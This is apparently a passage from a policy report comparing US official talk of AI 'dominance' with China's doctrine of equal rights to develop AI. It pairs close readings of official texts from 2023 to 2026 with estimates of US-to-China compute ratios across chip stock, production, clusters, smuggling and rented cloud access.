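# US and Chinese official positions on AI dominance and equal development rights, 2023 to 2026, and the compute ratios they could support

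## What is a compute ratio, and how unequal is computing power today?

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Washington declared in 2023 that it would lead in AI, and it has spoken of dominance since January 2025. Beijing has declared since October 2023 that every country has an equal right to develop the technology. These positions would conflict if the two governments tried to negotiate a limit on computing power, because they would have to specify how much each side may have. Neither government appears to have named a division it would accept, so any number drawn from their declarations is an inference, and its meaning depends on what is counted.

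Compute is the processing power of the chips used to train and run AI models. It is usually measured against the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak operations per second on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. US export rules use a similar measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Its TPP is the same for 16-bit numbers, because it runs half as fast on numbers twice as long.

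Both measures reflect a chip's theoretical performance and leave out memory, the links between chips and software quality. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, has much less mature software than Nvidia, so H100-equivalents probably overstate the usable computing power of Chinese chips.

Governments focus on controlling chips because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to control. An algorithm can be sent by email, while advanced chips come from a handful of factories and have to be housed in large buildings that satellites can photograph. AI developers also need many chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 graphics processors and cites expert estimates that the number could reach millions by 2030. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND,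 expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year and said the American advantage lay in the number and quality of chips.

The effect of that advantage depends on how the compute is used. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimated that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is close to the square root of the compute ratio because research is hard to split into parallel tasks. In deployment, a country with nine times the compute can run about nine times as many copies of a given model, and Parrack treats this as the more robust part of the US advantage.

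A compute cap would be an agreed limit on how much compute a country or developer may own, or may use for one training run. A compute ratio is US compute divided by Chinese compute, so 5:1 means the United States has five times as much as China.

### Four things to count

A compute ratio can compare two countries' stock, which is all the compute each has at a given time, or their flow, which is what each adds in a year. It can also compare the largest cluster on each side, meaning the most chips that work together at one site, or the compute that goes into each side's largest training run.

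| Count | Country A | Country B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 1,000 chips | 200 chips | 5:1 |
| Flow over the year | 400 chips | 40 chips | 10:1 |
| Largest cluster | 120 chips | 40 chips | 3:1 |
| Largest training run | 60 chips for 50 days | 40 chips for 75 days | 1:1 |

The last row is 1:1 because both runs use 3,000 chip-days. B's negotiator could correctly complain of a tenfold disadvantage, and A's could correctly reply that the two countries train equally large models. By the end of the year the stocks are 1,400 and 240, a ratio of nearly 6:1. The stock ratio rises whenever the flow ratio is higher than it, so a cap that froze the flow ratio at 10:1 would keep widening the gap in stock for years.

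### The balance in 2026

The most recent figure for the stock comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of roughly 7:1. Parrack uses 9:1. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* recommends that Washington aim for 8:1 or 9:1, which it describes as a bit below the current ratio. The published figures for the stock range from about 7:1 to about 10:1, partly because they count different things. Epoch's import figures count chips by where they end up, while its ownership figures count them by who owns them, wherever they are. By ownership, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of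 2025.

Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty about China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The paper used two methods. The first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted from legitimate buyers, then scaled up the sum to account for undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China by the volume a typical vendor handles. The two results overlapped, and a weighted blend gave a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the share of diversion that investigators detect, which the model lets range from 10% to 80%.

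By a rough calculation, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power is 12:1 if no chips were smuggled into China. It falls to just under 8:1 with Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, and to 5:1 at the top of Epoch's interval. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, so the world had around 20 million. If 72% of that was in the United States, the American stock was a little over 14 million. China's legal imports and domestic production came to about 1.2 million. These ratios are inferred from rounded figures, but a negotiator who counted only declared chips would still overstate the American lead.

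The best estimates of computing power produced each year are for individual companies. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. The average Nvidia chip is also far more powerful, so Nvidia's total is 23 million H100-equivalents to Huawei's 880,000, a ratio of about 26:1. Epoch based its Huawei estimate on the supply of memory, the scarcest component. Even at the ends of Epoch's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the company produces only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia, a ratio of about 17:1.

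The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates an even wider gap. Its figures for 2026 production, quoted in Feith's *AI American Dream*, are 6.89 million American chips and 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, counted in units of Nvidia's newer B300. The ratio is between 43:1 and 111:1. Much of the disagreement is over Huawei's production, since the Institute's range, converted to H100-equivalents, is well below Epoch's 880,000.

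None of these figures is a national flow, because Nvidia sells worldwide, Google designs its own chips, and China imports chips in addition to those Huawei makes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so on Epoch's figures those exports would provide more computing power than three years of Huawei's current output. The flow ratio depends largely on US export rules, which Washington can change quickly.

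The largest cluster is the measure of computing power that researchers can observe directly. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much heat its cooling units could remove, and from that how much power its computers could draw. From Huawei's sales record, allowing four months for installation, they inferred that the campus held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of an older model. Their estimated total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million, which makes the ratio about 14:1. The interval for Horinger alone gives a range from 8:1 to 31:1.

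Horinger may not be China's largest site. Cottier and Bye consider VNET's site at Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu likely to match or slightly exceed it. A table that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2026 also lists Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100-equivalents from January, which would lower the ratio to between 8:1 and 9:1. The Federal Reserve (2026), charting Epoch's cluster data up to July 2025, warned that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. It seems prudent to treat 14:1 as the ratio between two well-studied sites and to expect a somewhat lower ratio between the two countries' largest sites.

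The same comparison shows a smaller gap when measured in electricity. Horinger's working buildings can supply their computers with about 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and a site that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at 1,037. Epoch says about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The power ratio is therefore about 6:1. American chips do more than twice as much arithmetic per megawatt, which accounts for the rest of the gap in computing power. A cap on megawatts would be easier for inspectors to check than a cap on chip counts, but it would lock in that advantage.

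The compute used in each country's largest training run is the hardest compute figure to establish. Developers seldom publish how much a run used, and data centre size is a poor guide because operators split sites among many jobs and customers. The writer Dror Poleg charted training compute by country, using Epoch's database of notable models up to August 2026, and found that the United States and China together account for nearly all of it. But the chart combines many models and omits those without a published estimate, so it cannot give the ratio between the two countries' largest runs.

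Parrack's 3.5:1 ratio between leading labs is probably the nearest substitute. It is much lower than the national ratio because several American labs divide the American stock among them. Parrack also considers that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. Pooling would shift the ratio for the largest run without adding any chips, but the effect would be limited. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, on current trends, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the median estimate of China's entire stock at the end of 2025.

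### Rented chips, and whether the gap is growing

All these estimates of the stock count chips that a country hosts or its companies own. The Chinese totals therefore leave out chips that a Chinese developer can rent in another country, such as Malaysia, and use over the internet to train a model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading developers, including American ones, do not own the chips they use.

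Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese firms rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and the upper figure is what might conceivably be available, not an estimate of what is rented. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report relaying the *South China Morning Post*, puts remote access at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Adding 1 million to the Chinese side of the earlier calculation lowers the stock ratio from nearly 8:1 to 5:1. That somewhat overstates the effect, since both countries have bought many chips since the end of 2025, but the ratio of compute used is clearly lower than the ratio of compute owned.

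Access to rented compute can also be lost faster than access to owned compute. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described Chinese companies hurrying in early November to rent Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared Washington would restrict remote use. Two weeks later, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that, after a new US chip rule, sellers were refusing to supply cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese customers. If sellers keep refusing, the ratio of compute used will gradually rise back towards the ratio of compute owned.

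The hardware gap is very probably growing. The flow ratio between the two countries' chipmakers is well above the stock ratio, and as with countries A and B, this pulls the stock ratio up unless China imports heavily. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's unit output will slightly less than double in 2026, and its new Ascend 950 is weaker than the 910C on 8-bit arithmetic because Huawei has nearly used up its stockpile of foreign-made parts. Epoch expects that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could make for it in 2028, the share would be about 11%.

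The gap between the US and China also appears at their largest sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. By then, Colossus 2 in the US should have reached 1.8 million and a Meta site in Louisiana 3.7 million.

The Council on Foreign Relations overstates the gap when it claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's. On Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase from this year's level would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia will ship in 2026, so the Council must have started from a far lower estimate of Huawei's production. Epoch's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described Chinese hardware as closing the gap on paper, with poor software among the remaining obstacles, but Epoch's September 2026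 figures show the gap widening on paper too, to about 17.5-fold per chip in 2027. The main thing that could reverse the trend is a political decision to sell China more chips or let it rent them.

### Which texts count as official

Official doctrine is what a government says in laws, orders, strategies, leaders' speeches and statements to international bodies, which differ in weight. In the United States, statutes rank highest, and companies that break regulations made under them, such as the Commerce Department's chip rules, face penalties. An executive order binds federal agencies until a president revokes it, which a successor from the other party often does within days of taking office. A strategy like the AI Action Plan of July 2025 guides the administration but creates no legal duty by itself. Speeches and remarks to reporters rank lowest, although a president sometimes uses them to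 announce a policy change before it appears in any document. China also formally ranks laws above government regulations, but the Communist Party directs the state, so officials interpret both in light of the Central Committee's decisions and Xi Jinping's published speeches. Five-year plans and the opinions of the State Council, China's cabinet, set goals that ministries and provinces must work towards. The initiatives and position papers that Chinese diplomats circulate abroad carry great political weight when Xi launches them himself, but they do not bind Chinese agencies at home. Commentaries in state media and papers by government-linked scholars are useful evidence of official thinking in China, as think-tank reports sometimes are in Washington, but none of these are doctrine.

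The main texts, by date:

- July 2017: New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (China, State Council)
- 18 October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative (China)
- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110 (United States)
- 21 March 2024: UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 (sponsored by the United States)
- 1 July 2024: UN General Assembly resolution 78/311 (sponsored by China)
- 24 October 2024: National Security Memorandum on AI (United States)
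- January 2025: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (United States, Commerce Department)
- 23 January 2025: Executive Order 14179 (United States)
- 23 July 2025: "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (United States, White House)
- 26 July 2025: Global AI Governance Action Plan (China)
- August 2025: Opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative (China, State Council)
- March 2026: Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (China, National People's Congress)
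- July 2026: founding documents of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, WAICO (Shanghai)

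## What do US documents mean by AI dominance?

US officials wanted a lead in AI well before they called it dominance, and by the time they did, they had stopped saying how large a lead would be enough. Until 2022, US export controls followed what Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, called a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. He dropped that rule in the speech *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), saying that in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a ...".

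The old rule can be converted into a rough ratio of 8:1 per chip. Nvidia's V100 chip of 2017 performed about 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the H100, two generations later, performs about 990 trillion. This ratio is an inference, and it ignores how many chips each country owns. Sullivan's new rule doesn't provide a basis for even a rough ratio. An official who wants the largest possible lead can never say that a given lead is big enough, so a cap at any ratio looks like a concession. "Possible" could also mean achievable without unreasonable harm to trade and alliances, but Sullivan didn't spell that out.

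He was talking about export controls on chips. He named AI as one of several computing technologies, along with microelectronics and quantum computing. He said sanctions had forced the Russian military to use chips from dishwashers, and he concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary's capabilities over time as well as protect American ones. Three weeks later the Commerce Department imposed its first broad controls on AI chips bound for China.

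In his own AI texts, Biden preferred the word "leadership" and gave it a broader meaning. He wrote in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 that American leadership included developing safeguards and promoting them abroad, as well as making technological advances. The order also required companies to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about the capacity of 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers. These thresholds only determined what companies had to report and did not define a lead over another country.

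The National Security Memorandum of October 2024 was more competitive in tone. Biden wanted the United States to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and he warned that rivals were working hard to catch up. He also made international AI governance one of the memorandum's three objectives. The memorandum did not specify how large the US lead should be either. Looking back on these years on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan described the approach as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition". The Biden administration put numbers on its lead only in its last days, when it set chip quotas in the AI Diffusion Framework, which Trump's officials withdrew.

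### From leadership to dominance

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days into his second term. Its one-sentence policy section commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order defines artificial intelligence, by reference to a statute, but not dominance. Trump used "leadership" for what appears to be the same thing in the order's title and statement of purpose, and in the title of his 2019 order on AI, so "dominance" may not mean anything new. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, keeps a database of AI policies. Its entry, *Executive Order 14179* (2026), describes the real change as a shift from managing risks to removing regulatory barriers.

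In the rest of the sentence, "sustain" implies that the United States already had dominance in January 2025, so whatever lead it had then was enough to count. To "enhance" that dominance, it has to increase its lead. Trump wanted dominance "in order to" promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, so dominance is a means to those ends. A future administration could use that clause to defend a cap if it believed a cap served national security better than an unrestricted race. That is an inference from the grammar of one sentence, and the verb "enhance" counts against it.

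Vice President JD Vance presented the policy to other governments less than three weeks later. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he said the United States was the leader in AI and the administration planned to keep it that way. He promised the most powerful systems would be American-built, on chips designed and manufactured in America. The manufacturing promise was an ambition, since the Taiwanese company TSMC made nearly all of Nvidia's advanced processors.

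Vance also came close to naming a share when he predicted that over half of the roughly $700 billion the world might spend on AI in 2028 would go to the United States. The government's broadcaster, VOA, repeated the forecast in an editorial. But Vance was predicting investment, and he offered the figure as evidence that light regulation works, not as a lead that the United States had to keep.

### A close reading of the AI Action Plan

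The longest official account of dominance is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Executive Order 14179 required. It opens by quoting Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Trump was speaking of technology in general, with AI as his example, so his words are a poor basis for specifying a lead in chips. Taken literally, "unchallenged" would mean that no other country is trying to overturn the US lead, and no compute ratio can guarantee that. China is challenging the United States today despite a stock ratio of about 7:1 or more in the US's favor, so even the present gap would be too small on that reading.

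The verb "achieve" also implies that the United States doesn't yet have dominance. The introduction that follows carries the names of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State. It says that the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance and, within a few lines, that Trump has called on it to retain dominance. The three officials may have seen no difference, but the difference matters a lot for a compute cap. A deal that froze the current ratio would preserve US dominance if it already exists, but would stop the country short of its goal if it doesn't.

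The plan's main argument is that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards for AI and gain economically and militarily. A country would have the largest ecosystem whether it had 10% more than its nearest rival or ten times as much, so this claim alone would be compatible with a ratio only slightly above 1:1. The claim also leaves "ecosystem" undefined, and compute is at most one part of an ecosystem.

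It is also doubtful that the largest ecosystem will set global standards, since a smaller one can apparently do so by giving its products away. The White House concedes in the plan that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. In *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition of the plan from the Washington think tank CNAS, Caleb Withers observed that Chinese open-weight models were then ahead of American ones in both capability and usage. China had achieved this with a small fraction of American compute.

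The introduction then compares AI to the space race, which the United States won, and states that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Including allies could add their compute to the American side of the ratio. By Epoch AI's count, about 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in neither the United States nor China. If all of it counted as allied, the US-to-China ratio would rise only from about 7:1 to 9:1. That is an upper bound, because many of those countries are not US allies and some of the chips there serve Chinese customers.

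If dominance can include allies, an American president could in principle accept a lower national share as long as allies held the rest, and call the total a victory for the alliance. Most of the White House's plan weighs against this reading. The White House wants allies to build on American technology, to adopt American export controls, and not to sell China what American firms may not sell it. For allies that decline, it proposes secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to foreign goods made with American technology. *AI Action Plan*, the White House's web page for the plan, omits the allies from the corresponding sentence, which says "our Nation will win".

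The plan's introduction refers to "global competitors" without naming China. Later passages say that China has expanded its electricity grid while American capacity stagnated, and that American officials should test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. China is also named in the heading of a passage on countering its influence in international bodies. The passage on compute, the most concrete in the document, is about "foreign adversaries". The White House argues that denying them advanced compute is a matter of geostrategic competition and national security, because it brings both economic dynamism and new military capabilities. The plan recommends location checks on chips, closer monitoring of countries where smugglers divert them, and new controls on the component parts of chipmaking machines.

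The plan's passages on dominance, exports and compute controls don't specify how far behind an adversary should be. The plan does direct the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to compare regularly how far American, competing and adversary security services have adopted AI. It also directs the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems and "the state of international AI competition". Adoption and capabilities are sensible things to measure, but neither is a measure of compute. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS pointed out that the government lacked any standing capacity for such comparisons, because the intelligence agencies usually look abroad, the Commerce Department looks at home, and they rarely combine their findings. Without this capacity, the government would have trouble setting a margin even if it wanted one.

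### What does the lead consist of?

Later documents added new meanings without removing any. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order on exporting the American "AI technology stack", a package that includes chips, models and software. The order tied continued dominance to foreign adoption of American technology, standards and governance models. His December 2025 order on state AI laws repeated the policy of sustaining and enhancing dominance, but added that this should be done through a minimally burdensome national framework. It also directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court.

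The National Security Strategy of the same month refers to American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, driving the world forward. It also rejects global domination as a goal for the United States and commits to working with allies to stop any other power from achieving it, a passage that a Chinese negotiator might quote. The strategy presumably treats AI dominance as something narrower than global domination.

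*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), delivered in New Delhi in February 2026, gives the fullest official list of what the US lead in AI consists of, though it never uses the word "dominance". Kratsios said that individual American AI and chip companies were worth more than the entire FTSE 100, that the four largest AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year, and that more than three quarters of the billion people on leading American AI platforms lived outside the United States. He also called American services better and cheaper than their competitors for nearly every application, and American chips "many times more advanced and reliable than alternatives".

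| Text | What the lead consists of | Over whom | Required margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, September 2022 | Advanced chips and other foundational technologies | Competitors | "As large of a lead as possible" |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Technology and safeguards | No particular country | None |
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI, computing power, military and intelligence use | Strategic competitors | None |
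| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Undefined | The world | None |
| Vance, February 2025 | Most powerful systems, American-made chips | The world | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Size of ecosystem, models, chips, data centres, standards, exports, military use | Competitors and adversaries, with allies on the American side | "Unquestioned and unchallenged" |
| National Security Strategy, December 2025 | Technology and standards | The world | None |
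| Kratsios, February 2026 | Market value, spending, users, performance, chip quality | Competitor nations | None |

Some of these measures conflict. Suppose an American company sells a Chinese lab 100,000 chips. The sale increases American dominance as measured by market share, because another lab now depends on American hardware, but reduces it as measured by compute, because China has 100,000 more chips. Janet Egan of CNAS drew roughly this contrast between the two administrations, saying that Biden's officials relied heavily on restricting who could have advanced chips, while Trump's promote American technology overseas as a way of leading. Rubio said the plan would help ensure "the world continues to run on American technology", as reported in ABS-CBN's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance*.

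If dominance meant only market share, Washington could accept a much lower compute ratio, provided that China used American chips. The Action Plan does not go that far. In it, the White House offers the full stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" but proposes to deny compute to adversaries, so it applies the market-share definition to allies and a different one to China. Officials can still use the first definition to argue for selling China more chips, or the second to argue for selling it none. The definition they choose determines what a ratio would have to protect, but that choice is not explicit in any text in the table.

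In an essay for *Foreign Affairs* after leaving office, Sullivan wrote that to prevail in its rivalry with China the United States needs "a clear definition of success". As an official, he had replaced a defined lead of a couple of generations with one of no stated size. Leaving the size unstated can be useful, because a government that publishes the lead it requires also tells its rival how much it would be prepared to give away.

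### The refusal of global rules

A compute cap requires an agreement as well as a ratio, and the US position on agreements has become much clearer. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

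"We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in New Delhi that same month. He argued that bureaucracies and centralised control would hold back adoption, just as he thought fear had held back nuclear power for decades. He also said that rules justified by safety could become instruments of tyranny, and that a focus on speculative risks would entrench the leading companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for its "general atmosphere of fear", and described equity and climate as ideological obsessions that become excuses for centralisation.

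That last remark matters for any division of compute, because arguing that China deserves a larger share in fairness will not persuade an American official who regards equity as a pretext for control. An argument based on American security might be more persuasive.

Kratsios called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks necessary for public trust, and said governance must be local. The administration denounces global governance but is apparently still willing to sign some international declarations. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the United States did not join the statement from the Paris summit, but a year later it signed the India summit's Delhi Declaration along with 91 countries and organisations, including China.

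Trump was blunter when he spoke to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026). He now calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), a report by the Indian agency IANS based on the White House press pool, says he described it as "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. It also quotes him on attempts to control and stifle the technology: "we won't allow that to happen, frankly". He named no particular rule or proposal in the excerpts the pool circulated.

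Trump is much more likely to have opposed "globalist" regulation than "robust" regulation, which would cover American law as well. IANS reports "robust", but CBS, Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) and the Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) all report "globalist". That word also fits what Kratsios had said, and the contrast with Xi Jinping, who used the same meetings to ask that AI remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

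A compute cap written and policed by a UN agency would plainly count as globalist regulation, but a treaty between two governments, with each inspecting the other, is harder to classify. It would involve no global body and no bureaucracy above the nation state, which are the things Kratsios attacked. In the Action Plan, the White House favours "plurilateral" controls on AI technology, agreed among a group of countries, over sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies. Castillo and Kurtenbach note that Washington also tightened its own restrictions on remote access to advanced chips in the week of Trump's speech, so the administration is evidently willing to control compute when it runs the controls itself. A bilateral cap therefore seems to fall outside what the US has explicitly refused. On most views, though, it would conflict with Trump's broader promise to stop anything that stifles the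 technology, because it would limit how much compute American companies may own.

### Is the word a provocation or a slogan?

Critics of the language of dominance fear its effect on other countries, including friendly ones. "Words matter," Chilukuri wrote beside the plan's opening lines. He supported extending the American lead, but saw a tension between publicly calling for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology. Foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud companies, and about Washington using that dependence as leverage, as it had done with trade. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) predicted that any American hegemony in AI would rest on market power rather than multilateral leadership. A commentary in Asia Times described the plan as a vision of "a world controlled by all-knowing US technology".

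Chinese criticism of American strategy predates the shift in US officials' language from "leadership" to "dominance." In November 2022, two years before Executive Order 14179, Lamb (2022), a commentator for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, accused Biden's new National Security Strategy of a Cold War mentality. The same article discussed Sullivan's remarks on keeping the American lead in technology. Lamb was writing in a personal capacity, and one opinion piece is weak evidence of Beijing's views, but it suggests that a return to "leadership" would not by itself satisfy Chinese critics.

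Another reading is that the word "dominance" is meant mainly for an American audience. The administration uses it freely in other fields. It has a National Energy Dominance Council, although the United States produces only about a fifth of the world's oil. US industry groups picked up the term at once. In a White House collection of endorsements kept by the American Presidency Project, a network of smaller technology companies praises the plan as a step towards "securing America's dominance". Abroad, officials often choose other words. Kratsios spoke of leadership and partnership in New Delhi, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he was proud that the United States was the "world leader" in AI, according to Anadolu Ajansı.

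US officials describe dominance in two different ways. To foreign audiences, they present it as success in a fair contest. In Paris, Vance said that being the leader did not mean the United States wanted to go it alone. Kratsios promised "winning on the merits" in open competition and offered other countries infrastructure that they would own: "They build it; it's yours." He noted that Trump had repealed the diffusion rules, which had put partners such as India in a second tier.

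Domestically, the United States justifies AI dominance in terms of power. Sacks, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), said the United States must win the AI race "to remain the leading economic and military power". Ford's summary of the plan for the legal publication Lawfare, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), similarly describes it as making AI dominance foundational to national security.

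The answer about merit is reasonable for India but much weaker for China, because a competitor that is not allowed to buy the best chips is not in an open competition. The theory that "dominance" is a slogan may well be right about the word, which officials have never defined and drop when it suits them. But the plan's proposals to deny adversaries compute are written in ordinary administrative language, and officials can carry them out whether or not anyone says "dominance". An American president could probably sign a compute agreement and keep using the word, since almost any lead can be described as dominant, but would find it much harder to explain why the government had stopped trying to deny an adversary compute.

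## What do Chinese documents mean by equal rights to develop AI?

China asked for equality in AI before Xi Jinping gave the request its standard wording. In July 2023, its ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that equal access to AI products and services for developing countries was crucial to closing the gap between the global North and South (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). He also accused "a certain developed country" of building exclusive clubs and maliciously obstructing other countries' technology in pursuit of hegemony. He didn't name the United States, but Washington had imposed its first broad chip controls on China nine months earlier.

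The two complaints would call for different remedies. If the problem is that poor countries have too little AI, someone should send computing power to countries like Laos or Zambia, and the US-China compute ratio could stay the same. If the problem is that one rich country is holding others back, that country should stop, and the ratio could change a lot. Nearly all the later Chinese texts addressed to the world make both complaints, with varying emphasis.

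### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023, a day after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Zhang had made the same points in July, which weakens the timing as evidence that the two events were connected. The English version, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has a short preamble and eleven suggestions, two of which deal with equality between countries.

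The central sentence gives all countries "equal rights to develop and use AI", regardless of "their size, strength, or social system". These rights belong to states, not to people or companies, and the sentence doesn't specify who has a duty to uphold them. That is a serious gap because different rights require different things of others. A right to travel obliges others not to block the road, a right to schooling obliges someone to provide a school, and a right to vote gives every citizen the same number of votes. An equal right to develop AI could likewise mean a right to be left alone, to be helped, or to hold as much as anyone else. Only the last would directly produce a compute ratio, which would be 1:1 between the United States and China.

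The Chinese wording is slightly stronger than the English. The Chinese original says all countries "have" (都有) the right, while the English says they "should have" it. A government that withholds chips is therefore arguably violating an existing right under the Chinese wording, but only failing to follow a suggestion under the English. Some of this difference is style, since the translators phrased nearly every suggestion as "we should". China submitted the English version to the General Assembly as an annex to the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), so most governments have probably read that version.

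The Chinese sentence also puts 平等, which can mean "equal" or "equally", before the verbs, so it literally describes a right "to equally develop and use" AI. A negotiator could cite this as only weak support for a claim to equal amounts, which would need more explicit wording. In Chinese diplomatic language, 平等 usually describes the standing of the parties, as when a large country and a small one consult as equals.

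Chinese leaders usually say that countries are equal whether they are big or small, strong or weak, rich or poor. The Initiative's list of differences that don't affect equal rights keeps size and strength, leaves out wealth and adds "social system", the Communist Party's usual term for the difference between socialism and capitalism. "Strength" may well cover wealth too, but adding "social system" protects China at least as much as it protects a poor democracy.

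The English version is stronger on sharing than the Chinese. In English, China "calls for" global collaboration, shared knowledge and open-source technology, while in Chinese it only "encourages" (鼓励) them. Neither version obliges anyone to hand over a model or mentions handing over hardware.

In the Initiative, China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to create barriers and disrupt the global AI supply chain. "Unilateral coercive measures" is the UN's usual term for sanctions that states impose without the Security Council's authority. This language fits US chip controls well, but the Initiative does not mention computing power, and its closest reference to chips is "supply chain".

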